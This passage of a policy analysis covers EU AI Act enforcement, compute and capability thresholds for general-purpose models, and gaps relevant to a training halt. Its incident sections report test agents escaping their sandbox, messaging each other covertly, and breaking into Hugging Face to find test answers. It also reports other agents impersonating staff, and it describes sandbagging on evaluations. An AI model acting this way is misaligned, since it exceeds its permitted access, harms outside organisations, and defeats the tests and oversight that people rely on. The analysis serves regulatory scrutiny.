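| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law covers |

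By December 2026, the rules for new general-purpose models were fully in force, while the main requirements for high-risk systems were still a year or more away. Unless their design changes significantly, most existing high-risk systems never have to meet these requirements, and those intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to do so.

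## Gaps in the enforcement of the EU AI Act

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Three weeks earlier, models that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's computers, which gave the office a difficult first case. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model before its release and about which incidents a company has to report. The office also has few staff, and many national governments are late in setting up their part of the enforcement system.

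### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models, including its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could exploit flaws in software. To find the limits of their abilities, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The models worked on isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. As OpenAI (2026) explained on 21 July, the models, without being told to, got onto the internet through an internal server and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

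There were warning signs for weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents (copies of a model working on separate tasks) had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since May. Late that month, an OpenAI team noticed some of these messages and some forbidden internet access. But the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. By 11 July, the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm eight days later, and the company connected it to the break-in the next day.

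By then Hugging Face had found and stopped the intrusion itself. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had also told the police about the attack before it knew the source, and describes the immediate consequences as limited. The agents obtained some private data, but OpenAI says they did not affect its own customers' data. OpenAI locked away the prototype, delayed some of its training runs and called the incident a "warning shot".

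Anthropic also had this problem. In another incident that summer, one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report.

### Does the Act apply to a model under test?

Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The break-in happened during a test, and the prototype that did most of the damage was never meant for release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that this left enforcement unclear in this case. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers go further and say the exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority.

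This reading has some support elsewhere in the Act. The duties for general-purpose models fall on providers, and a company becomes a provider by putting a model on the EU market. On this view, a prototype that stays inside the company has no provider, so none of these duties apply to it, however capable it is.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. In its 2025 guidelines, it treats a model's life as starting with the large pre-training run and expects providers to manage systemic risks from then on. Under the Code of Practice, signatories should also assess risks at set points during development.

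Good arguments support this reading. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, and Article 52 can require a company to notify the Commission before training begins. These provisions would achieve little if everything before release were exempt. The Act's preamble also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, although a preamble cannot create a duty by itself.

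The Commission's case is strongest for a model that a company plans to sell, and weaker for one it never plans to release. The unreleased model could be more dangerous, because a company might keep its most capable model for its own AI research. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

The AI Office may not have to wait for a ruling in the Hugging Face case, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. According to OpenAI's August account, agents running on Sol reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset. The exemption covers only tests before a model's release, so the office could investigate OpenAI's handling of Sol if the model was already on the EU market. It could not investigate on this basis if a company had tested only unreleased prototypes.

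OpenAI could still object that the break-in happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The Commission could reply that the duties had already applied to new models for almost a year.

### Which incidents companies must report

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. This should make providers more willing to report, but they still have to decide which incidents are serious enough to report.

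OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, but Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required it to (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). Herbosch and Bastians (2026) think it did, but warn that the Act may not cover future incidents (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*). If the duty to report depends on whether a released model was involved, the AI Office might never hear about a worse incident that involved only a prototype.

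OpenAI did not report two other incidents, according to Euractiv's September article *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. The other concerned RubyGems, an online software library. Independent security researchers revealed that the agents had targeted it in May, and said that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack.

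Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" narrowly. That may be lawful, since the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be to require reporting. But the company with the most to lose from reporting makes the first judgement, and the AI Office can't easily check that judgement if it doesn't know about the incident.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports his complaint and describes two channels the Commission has opened besides the one for companies that build on a model. Members of the public can submit complaints, and people who work with AI providers can report breaches confidentially. The confidential channel is probably the most useful for incidents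 inside a laboratory, where outsiders can see little. Outsiders could see more of the RubyGems incident because the agents had left the laboratory's systems.

### The AI Office's staff

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people in July 2026. Agence Europe gives a slightly higher figure from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, who said that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

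These people have to supervise the most advanced models from every company that offers them in the EU, wherever the company is based. The GPT-4 paper's list of contributors and the IAEA's inspectorate in 2021 were each about seven times as large as this group. The comparisons are inexact because the AI Office mostly reviews documents and does not build models or guard nuclear material, but they give an idea of how thinly its staff are spread.

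A single incident can take a lot of work to investigate. OpenAI needed about five weeks to publish its full technical report on the break-in, even with complete access to its own records and help from the security firm CrowdStrike. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour separately. The AI Office would have to do similar work with less access, while also dealing with other providers.

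The Commission has tried to make up for this with outside help. In June it appointed the scientific panel's 60 members (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and the EU's cybersecurity agency also helps. These experts bring knowledge that would be hard to recruit on official salaries. But most panel members have university jobs, so they can advise on a case more easily than they can spend months on it.

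### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative and thinks the office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

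OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the office some documents about their incidents. Bot Mutiny reports that the office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. According to Constantin, one of the questions was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. The scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October.

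In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

By 6 December, nearly five months after the break-in, enforcement had consisted mainly of questions, and the EU was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations of both companies could open that month and lead to fines, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

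Axel Voss, a conservative German member of the European Parliament, thinks this is too slow. Uuk quotes him as saying that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods do not suit such a fast-changing technology. Uuk also describes an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's national leaders. In it, three civil society groups, two members of the Parliament and several researchers urge the leaders to ensure full enforcement of the Act, including fines and the removal of models from the market if necessary.

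The Commission has reasons to start with requests for information. It can evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it has is insufficient, and a company could challenge a hasty fine in court. Companies also have a reason to answer, because the Commission can fine them just for refusing a request, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. So far, the AI Office has asked for more information when answers were incomplete, which makes the slow start less worrying.

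The letter's complaint that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations is harder to answer. The signatories want the EU to develop the capacity to verify those declarations, including compute figures and test results. Asking providers more questions will not achieve this, because a company that has given one false figure can give others consistent with it.

### Delays in the member states

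National authorities must enforce most of the rules for AI systems that the AI Office does not supervise. Each government was supposed to name a single contact point for this work by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had reported theirs to the Commission, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高.

The postponement of the high-risk rules gives governments more time, but the prohibitions and most transparency duties already apply. A company that breaks them could face a prepared regulator in some countries but not in others.

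The AI Office's own powers over AI systems also need more work. In November the Commission was still consulting on procedures for using them, including time limits and companies' access to the evidence against them. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* supports most of the draft but asks for better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information. This protection matters because outsiders bring so many incidents to light.

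### The case that the Act is too heavy

Other critics think the Act's demands are the problem. The main complaints in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) are overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. The EU presented the Digital Omnibus as simplifying the rules, but Raposo calls its changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time.

The AI Act may have required too much at once, given that standards bodies and most governments have missed their deadlines. A small company that makes software for sorting CVs still has the same basic duties as before, while a large competitor can spread the compliance costs over many more customers. Because the technical standards are late, a company that starts complying early could have to pay for the work twice. The delay also prolongs the uncertainty for both companies about whether the rules will change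 again.

Stricter rules for frontier models could also have drawbacks. According to the *New York Times* report that Uuk summarises, the Commission's leaders have not decided whether to tighten regulation, partly because Europe could suffer economically and politically if other countries did not follow. The US government opposes international rules, arguing that they would hold back innovation. Virkkunen replies that good regulation builds the trust that innovation needs.

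The two groups of critics disagree less than they seem to. Raposo's objections mainly concern high-risk systems, whose makers include many small companies, while Voss and the signatories of the open letter worry about a handful of wealthy developers. The EU could reduce the paperwork for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, and still assign more investigators to developers like OpenAI. So far it has delayed the rules for high-risk systems without making them much simpler. It has also given the investigators new powers, but there are still few of them.

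### Rules based on intended use

A more basic criticism is that the Act's risk levels for AI systems depend on the use the provider intends, while a general-purpose model has no single use. Suppose one recruiter buys software that ranks job applicants, and another asks a general chatbot to rank the same CVs. The applicants face much the same risk of unfair treatment. Once the high-risk rules apply, the maker of the specialised software will have to assess it for that risk, but the maker of the chatbot may not, if it never intended the chatbot for recruitment.

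Article 25 of the Act partly addresses this. It gives the provider's duties to any company that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. The second recruiter might then be responsible for assessing a chatbot whose training data it has never seen. Critics who find the Act too heavy can object that this gives the duties to the party least able to carry them out, while those who find it too weak can object that regulators will rarely learn of such uses, because the recruiter needs only an ordinary chatbot account.

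Agents make it harder to classify AI systems by their intended use. OpenAI intended its models to solve a cybersecurity test, not to attack Hugging Face. No list of sensitive uses would have put the prototype in a higher risk level, because the danger came from what the model could do when it pursued an ordinary task in an unexpected way.

Use-based rules still make sense for many harms. An unfair loan decision can harm the applicant whether it comes from a frontier model or a simple formula, so regulating the decision is reasonable. For harms that a model could cause in almost any use, the Act relies on its separate duties for general-purpose models.

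The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, covers some of the gap. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under that law. According to Uuk's summary of her analysis, Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface considers the Digital Services Act the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, such as harm to children or elections. The AI Act is still necessary because the Digital Services Act does not regulate how developers build or train models. Böswald sees the main remaining gap as institutional and recommends that the teams enforcing the two laws connect their risk assessments. This would help with a widely used chatbot, but not with a prototype used only inside the company.

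## Whether classification by capability keeps pace with general-purpose models

EU negotiators settled on the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and it was still in the text on the European Commission's website in late November 2026. By then, governments and experts had been asking for an update for more than a year. Some also wanted the Commission to look more directly at what models can do.

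### The dispute over 10^25 FLOP

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly how many models exceed the threshold. Epoch AI has identified 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. The newest on its list date from mid-2025, so the total must now be higher. Epoch AI estimated some of the figures from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose compute it knew. Six of the 33 have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so they could easily be below the threshold.

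Forecasters expect the number of models above compute thresholds to grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to raise the threshold over time or cope with a large number of models.

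France and Germany want a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also support a revision. The independent experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice said in July 2025 that they had written it for about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the threshold might soon cover far more than the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that regulators could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

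Their main practical reason is the regulator's limited capacity. Stan put the AI Office's evaluation unit at 36 people, about one for each of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. But those models come from only about a dozen developers, and a company can use much of the same safety process for all its models, so the AI Office's workload should grow more slowly than the number of models.

Raising the threshold tenfold could also exempt too many models, including several of the most advanced ones it is meant to single out. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates of training compute for 25 of the 33 models, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, exceed 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's chief science officer has said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train.

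Few people defend 10^25 as exactly the right number, but a stable threshold helps companies, which plan large training runs months ahead. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, supports keeping compute as the measure for now, with a capability-based alternative. It argues that the amount of training data would be a worse guide, and that companies already have to track compute to report energy use.

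The Commission has not changed the threshold or ruled out changing it. It planned to brief member states in September 2025. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, though tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

The Commission should raise the compute threshold as training runs grow if it wants to follow the largest new models. If it instead wants to cover every model with a given level of ability, it should lower the threshold, because better training methods reach that level with less computation.

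### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a third of the Act's threshold. By Epoch AI's estimate, the original GPT-4 of 2023 took 2.1 × 10^25. The Act's presumption therefore covers GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3, which is newer and more capable. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips, while Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B.

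DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, builds on V3. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training took about 20 per cent of R1's compute, which would bring the total to roughly 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. No DeepSeek model is among the 33 that Epoch AI lists.

As early as spring 2025, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*) that many models were probably above the compute threshold, and that DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". He said the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and supplement it with measures of capability. The firm noted that the number of models above the threshold was a reason to raise it, while DeepSeek's result was a reason to lower it.

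Lowering the compute threshold would be a clumsy solution, because a threshold low enough to include DeepSeek-V3 would also include weaker models such as Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which took about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort, because that could bring in many old models that nobody considers dangerous.

OpenAI has also moved away from larger and larger training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend. OpenAI instead trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. If other developers do the same, a threshold that rises automatically with the old trend would soon exceed the compute used to train many of the best models.

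The Commission could instead designate a model like DeepSeek's individually, and Pinsent Masons thought the Commission was highly likely to consider this. To do so, the Commission would need evidence of what the model can do or how widely people use it.

### How a capability threshold works

A regulator who wants to classify models by a dangerous ability has to choose the ability, a test for it, a pass mark and a consequence. For example, the ability might be breaking into well-protected computers without human help. The test could use 100 programs with security flaws that the model has never seen, and the pass mark could be 20 successful attacks. A model that passed might need stronger protection against theft and stricter checks on its users.

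The Code of Practice already uses capability thresholds, but the developers choose them. Each signatory defines tiers of systemic risk, describes the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimates when its models will reach the next one. These detailed duties apply once a model is in the stricter class, and whether it is in that class still depends mostly on the 10^25 threshold.

The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, published six external studies in October 2025 that could help change this. The most relevant is *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, which Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren wrote for the Joint Research Centre. It measures general ability rather than one dangerous skill, in four steps:

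1. Experts choose a varied set of tests. The worked example uses MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions), MATH-level-5 (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).
2. Researchers run more than 30 models on all the tests. A statistical method called principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model.
3. The regulator chooses a reference model, which is GPT-4o in the example.
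4. A new model has high-impact capabilities if its combined score reaches the reference model's.

The combined score has the form

score = w₁ × MMLU-Pro + w₂ × GPQA + w₃ × MATH + w₄ × HumanEval

where the weights w₁ to w₄ come from the second step. To save money, a model that does badly on an individual test does not have to take the rest. The study recommends updating the tests, the weights and the reference model every six months.

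This would be a better measure than compute for a model like DeepSeek-V3, because it accounts for good data and efficient training. It also does not depend too heavily on any one test. The study cites earlier research in which three underlying factors explained 97 per cent of the variation in models' scores, so experts could replace one general test with another without greatly changing the ranking.

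However, a high general score does not prove that a model is dangerous. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposes adding tests for specific harms, since a model with unremarkable general scores might still help someone carry out a cyberattack. Vanschoren considers the tests for cyberattacks fairly mature but those for manipulation still at an early stage.

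*A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes scoring models in four areas of thinking to judge how general they are. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a proposal to count users, using figures that most companies already collect.

The Act's scientific panel could help to turn these ideas into official tests, though its members have been in place only since June 2026.

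### Can the rules keep up with the tests?

AI models now master difficult tests quickly. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3, then among the best models, scored 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. By the following April, GPT-5.5 had reached 85 per cent, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The ARC Prize Foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026, when leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard set-up and 100 per cent with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

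Progress in mathematics has also been faster than expected. Benjamin Todd, a writer more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, had predicted that models would reach 32 per cent on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

The Commission would need a delegated act to add tests to the Act. It normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comments, and the Parliament and the Council later have three to six months to object. The table compares these periods with progress on the ARC tests.

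| Development | Time taken |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models go from 3 to 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 | 11 months |
| The best models go from under 1 to 70.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 | 8 months |
| Comments on a delegated act and time for objections | 4 to 7 months, plus drafting |
| The Digital Omnibus goes from proposal to law | 8 months |
| The Commission considers changing 10^25 FLOP, without doing so | About 18 months |

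If the Commission had started work on a rule using ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March, and had finished a draft in two months, the rule could have taken effect in September, or in December if the Parliament or the Council had asked for more time. By then the test would have been little use for telling the best models apart.

The 10^25 threshold is still in force. The legal procedure for changing it is slow, but the longest delay has been in deciding what to do. A delegated act begun in the spring of 2025 could have taken effect before the end of that year. The EU even amended the Act itself in 2026. The Parliament voted on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU, and the changes took effect in July. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital rules.

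Fast progress on a test is less of a problem when the test measures a fixed danger, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon, because the threshold still makes sense after every leading model has passed it. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its tests must be hard enough to distinguish those models from the rest.

The Joint Research Centre's proposal may have been partly out of date when it was published. It recommends dropping a test once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum score, but acknowledges that HumanEval may already have stopped distinguishing between leading models by May 2025, five months before publication, and that MMLU-Pro might be close to that point. GPT-4o also poorly represents the most advanced models of late 2026. The six-monthly updates could solve these problems, but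 only if the Commission can make them without a new delegated act each time.

Delay matters more when dangerous abilities spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best model with downloadable parameters was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If the Commission began writing a rule when a closed model first showed a worrying ability, people might be able to download a similar model before the rule took effect.

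The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter blamed part of the problem on staffing. They recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and creating a separate team to follow frontier developments, since nobody in the office had that job. Such a team could have new tests ready before the old ones became too easy.

### What the tests can miss

Test results depend on how the tester runs the model. If the threshold were 80 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra would fall short of it with the standard set-up and reach it with the adapted one. A legal threshold would have to specify the software, the tools and the amount of computation a model may use, or companies could choose the set-up that gave their models the lowest score. But a fixed set-up could understate what users later get the model to do. Open Philanthropy, a US funder of research on AI safety, says the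 science of capability evaluation is underdeveloped and researchers do not yet understand how much later enhancements will improve a model's performance.

Scores can also make a model look more useful than it is. Epoch AI's *Publications* page describes a November 2026 trial of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its general capabilities index. Developers can also raise scores by training on the test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the Joint Research Centre's study suggests keeping some questions secret.

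Under the AI Act, a developer would have a reason to aim for a low score, since it would have fewer duties if its model scored just below the threshold. It could train the model to do badly on known tests, a form of deliberate underperformance known as sandbagging. Secret questions also help against this, but a model might detect that it was being tested and underperform on any question. To discover the deception, an outside tester would then need access to the model's inner workings or training history, not just the ability to send it questions.

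Tests of dangerous abilities can themselves cause harm, as they did in the Hugging Face incident. In October 2026, agents in another organisation's safety evaluation looked for weaknesses in Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, though they obtained no private data. If regulators required many more such tests, they would also need to make sure testers could contain the models.

A model may also become more capable after release, so the Code has signatories keep monitoring their models and repeat the full risk assessment in certain circumstances. That is practical for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. If people have downloaded the parameters, the developer can repeat the tests but cannot restrict the copies.

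Developers can test a model's capabilities only once it exists. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers can state a run's planned compute with confidence up to two weeks before it starts, while the run typically takes two to six months. Developers can use the planned compute to forecast average performance across many tests, but forecasts for any single task are unreliable, and a dangerous ability may depend on just one or two tasks.

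The delay is less serious for the Act's duties that apply before release, since the developer can finish testing before releasing the model. It is more serious if the developer uses the model internally or somebody steals it before testing is finished. The Code therefore asks signatories to run lighter tests during development, at points they may define by training compute or time.

### Combining compute, capability and the developer

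Compute and capability tests have different weaknesses, so regulators could use compute as an early filter and then use capability tests to identify which models need close attention. Vanschoren suggests keeping the most expensive tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that companies intend for high-risk uses.

The filter could be set much lower than 10^25 FLOP if the first tests were cheap. The Joint Research Centre's study suggests that a test costing more than about $1,000 to run may be too expensive. Six tests at that price would cost $6,000 per model. Epoch AI counted at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, so testing all of them would have cost about $1.9 million plus staff time, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A filter at 10^23 FLOP would also have included DeepSeek-V3.

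The Act already has most of what classification by capability would require. The Commission could still require developers to notify it at 10^25 FLOP, then use test results to exempt weaker models above that threshold and designate stronger ones below it. Developers would need a quicker and more predictable way to contest a classification, as the experts behind the Code requested. The AI Office would also need enough staff to check the results, because developers would run many of the tests themselves.

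The threshold could also move with the frontier. Erben and colleagues suggest, as an example, a tenth of the compute of the largest known training run. If that run is GPT-6 Astra's, at an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would now be 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning found that such a rule would cover a much steadier number of models each year than a fixed threshold. The Commission could also avoid a new political dispute at every update.

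If the compute threshold rose with the largest training runs, a single very large run could release a company's competitors from the stricter duties, even though their models were as capable as before. Companies would find it harder to plan, and might time announcements of runs to influence the threshold. Like a fixed compute threshold, this one would also miss capable models trained with relatively little compute. A threshold based on test scores relative to the best model would avoid that weakness, but it would need frequent new tests and a stable way to combine them. Epoch AI changed the statistical method behind its capabilities index in November 2026. A change like that in an official index could suddenly move models across a legal threshold.

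Regulators could instead attach the duties to the developer. A company might qualify because of its total spending on AI, and its duties would cover all its frontier work, including prototypes it never meant to release. Spending is easier to estimate than a model's capabilities. Epoch AI calculates, for example, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. California's 2025 frontier AI law combines the two approaches. It places the heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million.

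The Code is already partly developer-based, because each signatory writes one safety framework that takes account of the models it is developing and using as well as those it sells. This suits a field where a dozen companies release and constantly update dozens of models. The main drawback is that a developer-based rule can overlook a small company that trains efficiently or improves a powerful model it has downloaded, so regulators would still need a way to designate individual models. The EU would also need new legislation to classify developers instead of models, because Article 51 lets the Commission change the thresholds and tests for models but not make that switch.

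## How the EU AI Act would fit a halt on large training runs

A halt would ban developers from training models above a certain size, whether or not they meant to sell them. The AI Act mainly sets conditions for selling and using AI in the EU. Under its first article, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act's main purposes are to improve the EU's internal market and promote trustworthy AI, with strong protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. For general-purpose models, the article lists only "harmonised rules for the placing on the market".

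The table compares the Act with what a halt would need, using the MIRI draft as the example. The ratings are inferences from the two texts. "Adaptable" means the EU already has a similar power that lawmakers could extend.

| What a halt must do | What the Act provides | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Define the runs it covers | A method of counting training compute, and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP that the Commission can change | Supplied, though the threshold is ten times MIRI's limit |
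| Learn of a run beforehand | Notice within two weeks of the developer knowing that its model will pass the threshold | Adaptable |
| Locate chips | No register | Absent |
| Inspect data centres | Visits to premises in the EU, but only to enforce the rules on certain AI systems | Adaptable inside the EU, absent elsewhere |
| Stop a run | Power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but not to stop its training | Absent |
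| Punish a breach | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Adaptable, because training a large model is not itself a breach |
| Reach foreign developers | Duties for any company that puts a model on the EU market | Supplied for companies that sell in the EU, absent for others |

### What a halt could reuse

The counting rules are the easiest part to reuse. The European Commission has already worked out two ways to estimate training compute, when to include synthetic data, and how to treat low-precision arithmetic. Negotiators could copy most of this and drop the exclusions that a cheater would exploit, such as the one for the parent model's compute in distillation.

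They would also have to replace the rule on modified models. Under the Commission's one-third indicator, another company could add about 10^24 FLOP of training to DeepSeek-V3 without becoming a provider. That is ten times the MIRI draft's limit on further training of an existing model.

Notification would also be useful, because it can fall due long before training ends. *Recital 112* of the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains that developers can tell early that a model will pass the threshold, because large runs take a lot of planning and companies allocate the computing resources in advance. It adds that early notice is especially important for open-source models, because the Act's safeguards may be harder to apply once a model is public. Supporters of a halt want to act before training for much the same reason.

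Developers already have a working channel for notifying the AI Office, which has received information from providers since the duties began in August 2025, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. But a developer that has given notice can start training without waiting for a reply. A halt that allowed some runs under licence would need a waiting period like the one in the EU's merger rules. Companies must notify the Commission of a large merger and normally may not complete it until the Commission approves. Lawmakers could apply the same principle to training runs, which would also give inspectors time to visit the data centre.

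The Commission's power to demand information would help expose false declarations, since Article 101 allows it to fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Under Article 93, the Commission can also ask a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, which would remove part of the reward for a forbidden run. However, the article does not provide for deleting the model, so the company could go on using it internally or sell it elsewhere.

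### Duties that depend on the EU market

The Act regulates only general-purpose models that a company puts on the EU market, as *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points out. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that never leaves the company still counts as on the market if the company uses it for internal work that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. Recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes other purely internal uses.

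An unreleased model that runs part of a public chatbot service might therefore be covered. A model that a company uses only to discover better training methods fits this definition less easily, and this is the kind of model that Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

Under the guidelines, a foreign developer can also stay outside the Act by clearly and unequivocally excluding its model from the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider. This is a reasonable way to make someone responsible for the product, but it lets the original developer train a model of any size without any duty under the Act.

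For models that do reach the market, the 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption, which the provider can try to rebut with evidence about the model's abilities. The MIRI draft also allows exemptions, but a developer would need one before it started training, whereas under the Act a company can train the model while the Commission considers its arguments.

The AI Office has few ways to independently check the compute figures it receives. It can ask for documents about the computing resources behind a model, but it keeps no register of chips. The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive is a partial starting point, because it requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy performance. At one kilowatt per chip, that covers sites with about 500 H100s or more. The reports do not list individual chips, so lawmakers would have to add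 that requirement.

The Commission's power to evaluate models does not include visits to data centres. The EU could extend the Digital Omnibus's inspection powers to training, but its officials would still have no right to enter data centres outside the EU, such as those in Texas or Inner Mongolia. Most of the large sites that Epoch AI has mapped are in the United States.

### National security and scientific research

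A halt would also have to remove two other exclusions in Article 2. The first protects member states' powers over national security. The second exempts AI systems that anyone, including a private company, sells or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Military use alone does not exempt a model that its developer also sells to civilian customers.

This exclusion is a serious weakness because a government that wanted to break a halt would probably do so in a secret military or intelligence project. The MIRI draft covers military chips, though with lighter inspections at sensitive sites. The EU could not easily amend the Act to do the same. According to *Recital 24* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the exclusion rests partly on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to each member state. Each of the 27 governments would probably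 have to agree to inspections of its own military sites.

The other exclusion covers models of any size that developers create and use for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A public laboratory could train a model with 10^26 FLOP and have no duties under the Act if it used the model only for research. Recital 25 justifies the exclusion by the need to support innovation and respect freedom of science (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

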